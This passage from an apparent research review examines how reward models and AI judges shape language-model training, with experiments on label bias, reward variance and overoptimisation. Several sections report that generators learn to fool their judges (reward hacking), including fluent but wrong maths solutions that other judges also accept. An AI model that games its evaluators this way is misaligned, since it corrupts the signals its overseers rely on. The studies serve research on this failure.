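Lambert describes human labels as noisy but fairly free of bias, and AI labels as biased but low in noise. The difference matters when labels are plentiful. Suppose that for some kind of request people prefer the joking answer 60 per cent of the time, while an AI judge prefers it 45 per cent of the time. With 100,000 AI labels, a developer would get a very precise estimate of 45 per cent and would train the generator to stop joking. With 400 human labels, the estimate would be 60 per cent, give or take about five points, which is less precise but correctly shows that people usually prefer the joking answer.

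A few human labels might therefore correct a large number of AI ones. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and over several rounds people relabelled those it had most likely got wrong. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent on Anthropic's dialogue data, where people supplied 6 per cent of the labels, and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent on the Reddit summaries, where they supplied 7 per cent. Lee and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. The results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues already had a human label for every pair, which left less for the AI labels to add.

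*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the same problem formally. If $g$ is the probability that people prefer one answer to another and $\tilde g$ is the judge's probability, the judge is biased wherever the two differ. Suppose a judge copies people's choices but flips 40 per cent of them at random. Then

$$\tilde g = 0.6\,g + 0.4\,(1-g) = 0.4 + 0.2\,g,$$

which turns a human preference of 60 per cent into one of 52. The preference shrinks but never changes sides, so enough AI labels would still recover it, which is not true of the judge that undervalues jokes.

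Comparisons of evaluators trained on human and synthetic labels have given mixed results. For *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 70B as a judge, once on synthetic preferences and once on a human-labelled collection called HelpSteer2. Training on the human labels brought smaller gains in each round and no higher final score on RewardBench. However, a reward model that other researchers had built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the same human labels did slightly better than the judge, so the labels may suit reward models more than judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests that good human labels were still worth paying for. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected over 40,000 human-labelled examples, and their reward models scored 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier ones.

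*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models trained on data that people and models curated together, also provides some evidence about generators. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.2 on four chat benchmarks when trained against a 4-billion-parameter reward model from this family, compared with 31.6 when trained against an older Skywork reward model. But the two reward models differ in their base model as well as their data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the way the labels were made caused the gain.

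None of these later experiments uses Lee and colleagues' design, in which humans and an AI model label the same pairs and people compare the trained generators. Their result for PaLM 2 is good evidence about short summaries and ordinary dialogue, but weak evidence about long research reports or large software projects, which people also find hard to judge.

### What developers report

Developers use AI feedback for more than replacing annotators. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model partly with rewards based on its own votes. DeepSeek uses a program to check answers where possible, as in some mathematics and coding. For more general requests, it follows the approach of Constitutional AI, and DeepSeek-V3 votes on the quality of answers, guided by written principles.

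Combining repeated verdicts from one model can cancel its random errors but not its misconceptions, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five reasoned verdicts, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement with people. DeepSeek reports that its method significantly improved its model's performance in subjective evaluations but gives no figures.

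Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, an open model with a trillion parameters, also judges its own answers, using rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that are judged separately, in place of one overall verdict. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 weighted items. For a question about kidney stones, an essential item worth 5 points might require the answer to name a CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test. Important items are worth 3 or 4 points and optional ones 1 or 2, while common mistakes subtract 1 or 2. An answer that meets an essential item worth 5 and an optional one worth 1, misses an important one worth 3, and loses 1 point for a mistake scores 5 of a possible 9 points.

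Rubrics may make a judge fairer. In tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, judging qualities one at a time reduced self-preference by nearly a third in four models. But a rubric can't help with a quality it leaves out, and if models from the generator's own lineage both write the rubric and judge with it, the same blind spot can affect the rubric and the verdicts.

For mathematics and coding problems, Moonshot AI based rewards on known solutions or unit tests instead of the model's opinion, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot also uses the current model's attempts at these tasks to keep updating the critic, so that its judgment keeps up with the generator. This addresses the problem Lee and colleagues saw in reward models trained only on the starting generator's answers.

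It is less clear whether this training also makes the critic better at judging a research report. The hope is that a model that learns to spot errors in mathematics will also spot them in prose. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training without preference labels barely improved a small model's judging. Kimi K2's critic may do better, because the model is far larger and the critic trains on judging as well as solving.

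Kimi K2 beat other open models on a range of benchmarks, but that result can't be credited to self-judgment in particular, because pretraining, synthetic examples of tool use and rewards from unit tests also contributed. Measuring the effect of self-judgment would take another training run without it, which is expensive at this scale. A developer's report is therefore good evidence of which methods and checks the developer uses, but seldom of how much a method improved the model.

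In a post on their paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind expect today's AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation. A single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time. Even in coding, unit tests miss some qualities, such as whether the program will be easy to maintain. They envision people writing the rules for the judging, auditing the results and revising the rules.

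Under that arrangement the critic would usually be weaker than the model it trains, so training would lack the benefit that Sharma and colleagues traced to a stronger critic. Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint run suggests that some improvement is possible without a stronger critic. But when Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team trained generators directly on the verdicts of a smaller, frozen judge, all the generators learned to fool it. Only adding an opponent to criticise the answers reduced the problem.

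## Experiments that compare reward models by the policies they train

Lee and colleagues' evidence that more accurate labels train a better generator comes from only two generators. Testing whether this holds generally takes many expensive training runs that start with the same generator and vary only the evaluator. The few such experiments mostly use small models. In them, very bad evaluators produce bad generators, but above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate evaluator often doesn't produce a better generator.

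### Choosing answers and training on scores

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them right, and earns a point if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

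Malik and colleagues first tested how well 113 reward models choose among answers. Tülu 3 8B SFT, the Tülu checkpoint that has been through supervised fine-tuning only, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven ordinary benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The quality of the picks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the picks were less useful for comparing the reward models.

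They then used PPO to train the same generator with 17 of the reward models they had built. Before PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Generator after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, with Tülu preference data | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
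| Three built on Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, with only Skywork's preference data | 65.8, 67.1 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5, 72.1, 72.6 | 54.7, 55.7, 56.4 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 |

The benchmark predicts training results well at the bottom of the range. The reward model that scored far below guessing made the generator much worse, and the one that scored close to guessing left it unchanged. But results level off across the nine reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5, and the lowest-scoring of these trained a slightly better generator than the highest-scoring did. Two of the nine had the same base model, data and settings, yet their generators differed by 0.8 points, so chance could explain most of the 1.2-point range among the nine generators.

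Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.7. Without the worst reward model, it falls to about 0.2, while the correlation with best-of-16 on the same 16 models is still about 0.9. All nine generators finished close to the DPO version, so the levelling off may come from a limit in the preference data or the generator itself, and doesn't have to mean that better judgment is useless.

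The results for the three reward models built on Llama are harder to explain. These models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16, yet PPO with them barely improved the generator. One pair of runs isolates the effect of the base model, because both reward models were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The reward model built on Llama scored 9.5 points higher than the one built on Tülu on RewardBench 2 and 1.1 points higher in best-of-16, but the generator trained with it scored 3.1 points lower.

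Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the generator's own lineage. The two lineages they compared differ only in post-training, since both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models built on a later Tülu checkpoint worked about as well as those built on the generator's own starting checkpoint.

The Llama-based reward models could judge Tülu's answers well at the start of PPO, since the answers in best-of-16 came from the same generator. Late deterioration is also an unlikely cause, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model, but all the answers in a PPO run come from one generator, so it isn't clear how much this bias matters. The cause must involve either the sizes of the scores, which best-of-16 ignores, or the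 new answers that the generator writes as training changes it.

Results also fell, though by less, when the reward model and PPO were trained on different prompts. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data did worse when PPO used prompts from Tülu's preference data, and adding Tülu's data to Skywork's eliminated the drop. But Tülu's data also include answers written by the generator's starting checkpoint, and those answers may have helped as much as the prompts did.

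The experiments used only one generator, and every reward model shared its tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, because PPO is complicated to program when the tokenizers differ. They included no reward model from an unrelated family such as Qwen. They also did not test the reverse pairing, a Llama Instruct generator with a reward model built on Tülu. The results could therefore mean that the generator and reward model need matching lineages, or that these Llama-based reward models would train any generator poorly.

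An earlier experiment had found accuracy to be a better guide. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine published reward models each ranked the answers, and the researchers paired each model's top answer to a prompt with one it ranked lower. They used DPO to train one generator on each reward model's pairs, then put the generators on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy at predicting human preferences correlated best with the results, at 0.77. Their scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

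Frick and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also found this correlation by comparing many measures. Reward model size was not a reliable predictor either. The generator trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest, slightly below what Llama scored before this training.

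The algorithm may explain why accuracy did better in this experiment. DPO and best-of-N sampling use only the order of the answers, whereas PPO also uses the sizes of the scores, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

### Why nearly equal scores teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a generator extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all of the generator's answers to a prompt, which they call low reward variance. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can then do better.

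The simplest case shows why. Suppose a generator chooses from a fixed list of answers, and each answer $y$ has an adjustable number $\theta_y$, with probability $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Let $r(y)$ be the evaluator's score and $V$ the average score of the generator's answers. PPO and GRPO belong to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. In its basic form, without a KL penalty, such a method changes $\theta_y$ at the rate

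$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big].$$

Only the difference from the average counts, so an evaluator that gives every answer about 0.97 produces tiny changes. If $q(y)$ is an answer's true quality and $Q$ the average quality, then $Q$ rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big[r(y)-V\big]\big[q(y)-Q\big] \;\le\; \sigma_r\,\sigma_q,$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ are the standard deviations of the scores and of true quality over the generator's answers. Perfect ranking can't raise this limit.

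Two evaluators might score the same four equally likely answers. One ranks the answers correctly but gives them scores in a narrow range, while the other swaps two of them in the ranking but spreads its scores out.

| Answer | True quality | Compressed evaluator | Spread-out evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.965 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.1 |

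The compressed evaluator orders all six pairs correctly and the spread-out one orders only five correctly, so an accuracy benchmark would favour the compressed one. If best-of-four sampling drew one of each answer, it would pick A with either evaluator, because both score A highest. But by the formula above, average quality initially rises about 33 times as fast with the spread-out evaluator.

If the training objective includes a KL penalty, training longer isn't enough to make up for a compressed evaluator. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exact solution of the standard objective raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.54 with the compressed evaluator and to 0.90 with the spread-out one.

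Multiplying the compressed scores by about 30 would fix the problem here, and many PPO implementations do something similar by rescaling advantages across a whole batch. Rescaling works less well when an evaluator separates answers clearly on some prompts and barely on others, because the first kind of prompt then dominates the batch.

GRPO avoids this problem because it divides each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation. The compressed scores become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the spread-out ones become 1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and −1.37. The compressed evaluator now improves quality about 11 per cent faster, because its scores are in the right order and their narrow range no longer matters.

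This holds only if the scores are exact. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the spread-out evaluator would almost never change its order, but the compressed one would put B above A 36 per cent of the time, and division would enlarge the errors along with the real differences. If a judge gives all four answers the same score, division has no differences to enlarge. Division also can't correct a wrong order, so the spread-out evaluator still rewards C over B.

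Variance in an evaluator's scores helps only if better answers get higher scores, since random scores can also vary widely. RewardBench 2 tests something close to this with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does better on them if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right ones.

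The same evaluator's scores can have high variance with one generator and low variance with another. Suppose an evaluator always gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. If a generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a generator that is right half the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. The second generator might learn more from an evaluator that sometimes misjudges correctness but gives higher scores to clearer right answers. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks that test reward models separately from the generator are fundamentally limited. Variance can also fall as a generator improves, so an evaluator that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

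Low variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-16 and badly in PPO. They may have ranked Tülu's answers well but given them similar scores. Comparing how much scores from the two kinds of reward model vary on Tülu's answers would test this conjecture with little compute. Malik and colleagues reran PPO with the Llama-based models and a lower KL penalty, $\beta = 0.0325$, and the gap remained. But lowering the penalty this much has the same effect on the objective's optimal policy as multiplying every score by about 1.5, which would do little for scores as compressed as those in the example.

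### Errors that matter and errors that don't

The formula for how policy gradient changes $\theta_y$ also implies that some wrong scores do more damage than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify wrong scores as harmful, benign or beneficial. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a generator much simpler than a neural network.

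A scoring error usually does little harm if the wrong score is below the average score of the generator's answers, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. If the average is 0.5, it hardly matters whether a terrible answer gets 0.1 or 0.3. The error does matter if it gives the best answer a below-average score.

An error is also benign if the generator almost never writes the wrongly scored answer, because the error's effect is multiplied by the answer's probability. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, so an error that is harmless in a short run may do harm in a longer one. The theorem guarantees that the trained generator's probabilities stay within one percentage point of what correct scores would produce only if the wrongly scored answers are very rare at the start. With a scoring error of 1 and standard-sized features, their combined initial probability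 must be below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below one in 24 billion for two units.

A reward model's errors can help training because, with correct scores, a common, mediocre answer can take probability that would otherwise go to a rare, excellent one. Suppose a generator writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half the time, a useless one worth 0 in 49 per cent of cases, and an excellent one worth 1 in the remaining 1 per cent. The average score is 0.31. With correct scores, the push towards the mediocre answer is $0.5 \times 0.29$, or 0.145, and the push towards the excellent one is $0.01 \times 0.69$, or about 0.007. As the generator settles on the mediocre answer, the average approaches 0.6 and progress becomes very slow. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long.

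If the evaluator mistakenly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average score falls to 0.01, and training makes only the excellent answer more likely. Quality then hardly improves until the excellent answer becomes common, whereas with correct scores it climbs quickly towards 0.6. The error therefore helps only if training lasts long enough.

The reverse error, in which a poor answer gets a middling score, can also stall training, even if the score is too low for the policy to favor that answer in the end. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can harm training even when the scores are accurate, if the generator writes such answers much more often than fully correct ones. This is relevant to rubrics, which give partial credit by design.

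Shang and colleagues also devised versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm training. These usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did in tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. In some cases their correlation with the results was still weak, so knowing which errors are harmful in theory doesn't yet make training results easy to predict.

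### A small judge and a larger, more accurate one

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in which the more accurate judge trained the worse generator. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base to answer science questions. A judge decided which items on a rubric each answer satisfied, and the weighted total was the reward.

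Most of the judges were probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal state after it has processed the question, the answer and one rubric item. A probe is trained to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the item as satisfied, while the language model stays unchanged. For comparison, another judge generated its verdicts as text. GPT-4o then graded each trained generator on 100 new questions. In the table, agreement with GPT-4o is a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied items.

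| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Generator's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 (0.170 to 0.301) |
| 0.6-billion probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490 to 0.631) |
| 1.7-billion probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573 to 0.708) |
| 4-billion probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514 to 0.659) |
| 8-billion probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432 to 0.575) |
| 8-billion written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662) |

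The 8-billion probe was the most accurate judge and trained the worst of the five generators. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The difference between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion probes is large enough to take seriously, although repeated runs would make it more convincing. Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and they fitted the probes used in training separately, on fewer labels.

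They suggest that the larger probe's scores were saturated. They examined eight groups of four answers from each of three runs after 800 steps. The 8-billion-parameter probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005. For the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, the average standard deviation was 0.032, and only one of the eight groups had all four scores above 0.95.

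GRPO complicates this explanation because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a spread of 0.0005 doesn't by itself make the changes to the generator small. Saturation would slow learning only if differences that small were mostly noise, which is plausible, but the measurement doesn't establish it.

The saturation may also be a result of the poor training rather than its cause. Xie and colleagues measured it near the end of training, on answers from a generator that the probe had already trained. A generator that had learned to fool the probe would produce the same scores. The probe gave those answers an average of about 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same generator 0.506 on the test questions. In one test answer that GPT-4o scored at zero, the generator repeated stray fragments of chat formatting. Measuring the spread of the probe's scores at the first step, before the generator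 had changed, would help separate the two explanations.

Spread alone doesn't predict which judge trains the better generator either. The written verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.102, three times that of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, but they agreed with GPT-4o much less often and trained a somewhat worse generator. This fits the idea that a judge needs both accuracy and spread.

Because GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the generators, Xie and colleagues did a blind check with human readers. The readers preferred the generator trained with the 1.7-billion probe over the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, and preferred the untrained one in six. They didn't compare the generators trained with the 1.7-billion and 8-billion probes, so the comparison between judges still depends on GPT-4o.

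### What belongs to the evaluator and what to the pair

A developer can learn some things about an evaluator without knowing which generator it will train. One is how long it takes to judge answers. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 25 hours with written verdicts. The developer can also measure how often the evaluator changes its verdict when it is given the same answer again, and check whether its scoring scale allows fine distinctions. A benchmark can also show that an evaluator is no better than guessing, which is reason enough to reject it.

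A reward model's measured accuracy depends partly on who wrote the test answers. Accuracy on a varied test set is a good guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, and perhaps for DPO, but a much poorer guide for choosing among decent reward models for PPO.

The spread of scores depends on both the evaluator and the generator, because the evaluator scores the answers the generator writes. The harm from an error also depends on both, since the same wrong score may be irrelevant for a generator that never writes the answer and serious for one that often does. Matching lineage and matching prompts are by definition relations between the evaluator and the training run. All of these can change during training, even with a frozen evaluator, because the generator's answers change.

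Before training, a developer can sample several answers per prompt from the generator to be trained, using a few hundred prompts, and have the evaluator score them. If the score differences between answers to the same prompt are no larger than the evaluator's random errors, or if people disagree with its ranking, the evaluator is a poor choice for that generator. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check covers only answers the generator writes at the start of training. To choose between two evaluators that both pass, the developer still needs a short training run with each.

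## Experiments that optimise a policy hard against a fixed judge

A short training run can make an evaluator look better than it is, because a generator may improve at first and get worse only after many more steps. Researchers therefore freeze an evaluator, train a generator against it for a long time, and score the generator during training by a standard not used to train it.

### The overoptimisation curve

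In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because having people rate every checkpoint would cost too much. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold rewards. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 generator against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling.

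The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

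In reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ but nearly the same $\alpha$. As an invented example, if $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises its height by about a third. A modest improvement in a reward model can therefore allow much more training before the generator gets worse.

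Simple random error can't explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Then half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, and the gold score never falls. A fall requires errors that grow as the generator moves away from the answers the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

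A KL penalty stopped the generator earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train the generator directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Judges that reason before they score

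Liu and colleagues applied the same design to LLM judges, with gpt-oss-120b as the oracle. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained these reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then rewarded them for matching its scores. In the main runs, the generators started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

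The table compares five kinds of judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, practice only | 86.0 | Fell |
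| 4B, reasoning, imitation then practice | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then practice | 89.3 | Rose |

The agreement scores would not have predicted these outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than any reasoning judge did, yet its generators ended badly. The two reasoning judges that scored about 86 produced generators with opposite results. All the generators ended with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them.

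Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the generators' decline and allowed a higher peak, much as in the 2022 experiments, but none prevented the decline. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Generators trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also got worse, though less severely. The successful 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer, and a version that wrote about 200 trained weaker generators on average.

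However, Liu and colleagues found that the generators trained under reasoning judges got high scores from both gpt-oss-120b and benchmark judges with answers that did not serve the user. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which fits the sudden discovery of a weakness in the judge better than a gradual improvement in writing. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2. Another Llama generator, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

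### When the oracle is also a model

A gold score can't reveal an error that the training judge and the oracle share. If the judge has weaknesses similar enough to the oracle's, the gold score may keep rising while the answers get worse.

This may be what happened with the reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the oracle's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge, because generators trained with judges that never imitated it got low scores from the oracle. But imitating the oracle's reasoning may also have passed on its blind spots, so that generators that learned to fool the judge also learned to fool the oracle. The experiment can't show how much of the reasoning judges' advantage was real. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in 2022, noting that their design leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

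An oracle from another model family offers only partial protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Qwen3 4B had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent. It was trained on its own verdicts, and the share of its answers that it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent while its accuracy stayed flat. As a control, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy then rose by about three points, and the judge did not overrate answers more than before.

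Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 per cent, up from 76; Qwen3 14B accepted 77 per cent, up from 57; and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57 per cent, up from 48. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55 per cent, up from 44. A second judge's approval is therefore weak confirmation that an answer is correct. Much of the judges' weakness was there before training, especially in Llama, so these figures don't show that training created most of the shared errors.

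Several experiments described earlier used GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the grader. Their short-term gains may well be real, since Liu and colleagues' generators took hundreds of steps to exploit a strong judge. But after long training, a high score from a model is not enough to show that a generator improved. Someone has to read a sample of the final answers, or a program has to check them.

### Judge quality or the gap between judge and generator

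*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and later work cites it for that claim. The researchers weakened the judge while keeping the policy the same, by switching off the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The policy then learned to fool the judge sooner. But the change made the judge worse in absolute terms and also put it further behind the policy, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

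The answer affects how long developers can use a judge. If the gap between judge and generator matters, they need a better judge for each stronger generator. If the judge's own quality matters instead, they could keep using a good judge to train generators even after those generators surpass it.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two by pairing different generators with different judges. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. They were combined with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to make 12 pairings. The judge was shown a problem and a solution and asked if the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No".

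Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The depth of hacking is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0},$$

where $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and $F$ is the share it accepts later. If the share rises from 27 per cent to 86, the generator has gained about 81 per cent of the false approval that was left to gain. The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller generator.

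| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking, steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9 |

Across all 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (95 per cent interval −0.80 to 0.34). The correlation with the AUC was stronger, but Wang could not formally separate the two measures. The gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the generator's accuracy. With only two generators, the generator's accuracy takes only two values, so the gap and the AUC largely rise and fall together.

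Some individual comparisons are evidence that the gap does not set the depth. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small generator than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, yet the small generator reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, and its final depth was 0.40 higher. Four judges trained both generators. If the gap set the depth, the stronger generator should have reached a greater depth with all four, but it did so only with Qwen2.5 7B, and only by 0.04. The 2022 experiments support the same conclusion. When Gao and colleagues trained generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

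These experiments don't settle what happens when the generator is much more capable than the judge, which is the case that worries DeepMind. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the generator. The one smaller judge solved problems about as well as the generator and came from a different model family, so its results don't isolate the effect of using a weaker judge.

Judge size alone doesn't predict how easily a judge is fooled either. Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, but among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters the depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. The generators were also Qwen models, so sharing a family with them didn't make the Qwen judge especially easy to fool. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a judge shares its generator's errors, although the Qwen judge was also the most accurate to begin with.

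The generators mostly fooled the judges with fluent but wrong solutions. In one, every step is correct except the last, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points on average, and some lowered it drastically. To test whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger generator gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had prevented an improvement it could have made. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But its accuracy didn't collapse under the correct reward, so the judges probably did cause the falls to 2 and 9 per cent.

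This is a small study by one researcher, with two to four runs per pairing, one task and judges that didn't reason in writing. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 carried out all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. The experiment should be repeated with stronger generators before anyone relies on the correlation.

### What carries over to new questions

A trained generator has no access to the judge on new questions, so the judge's influence depends on what the generator has learned to recognise. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 runs with fixed graders. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

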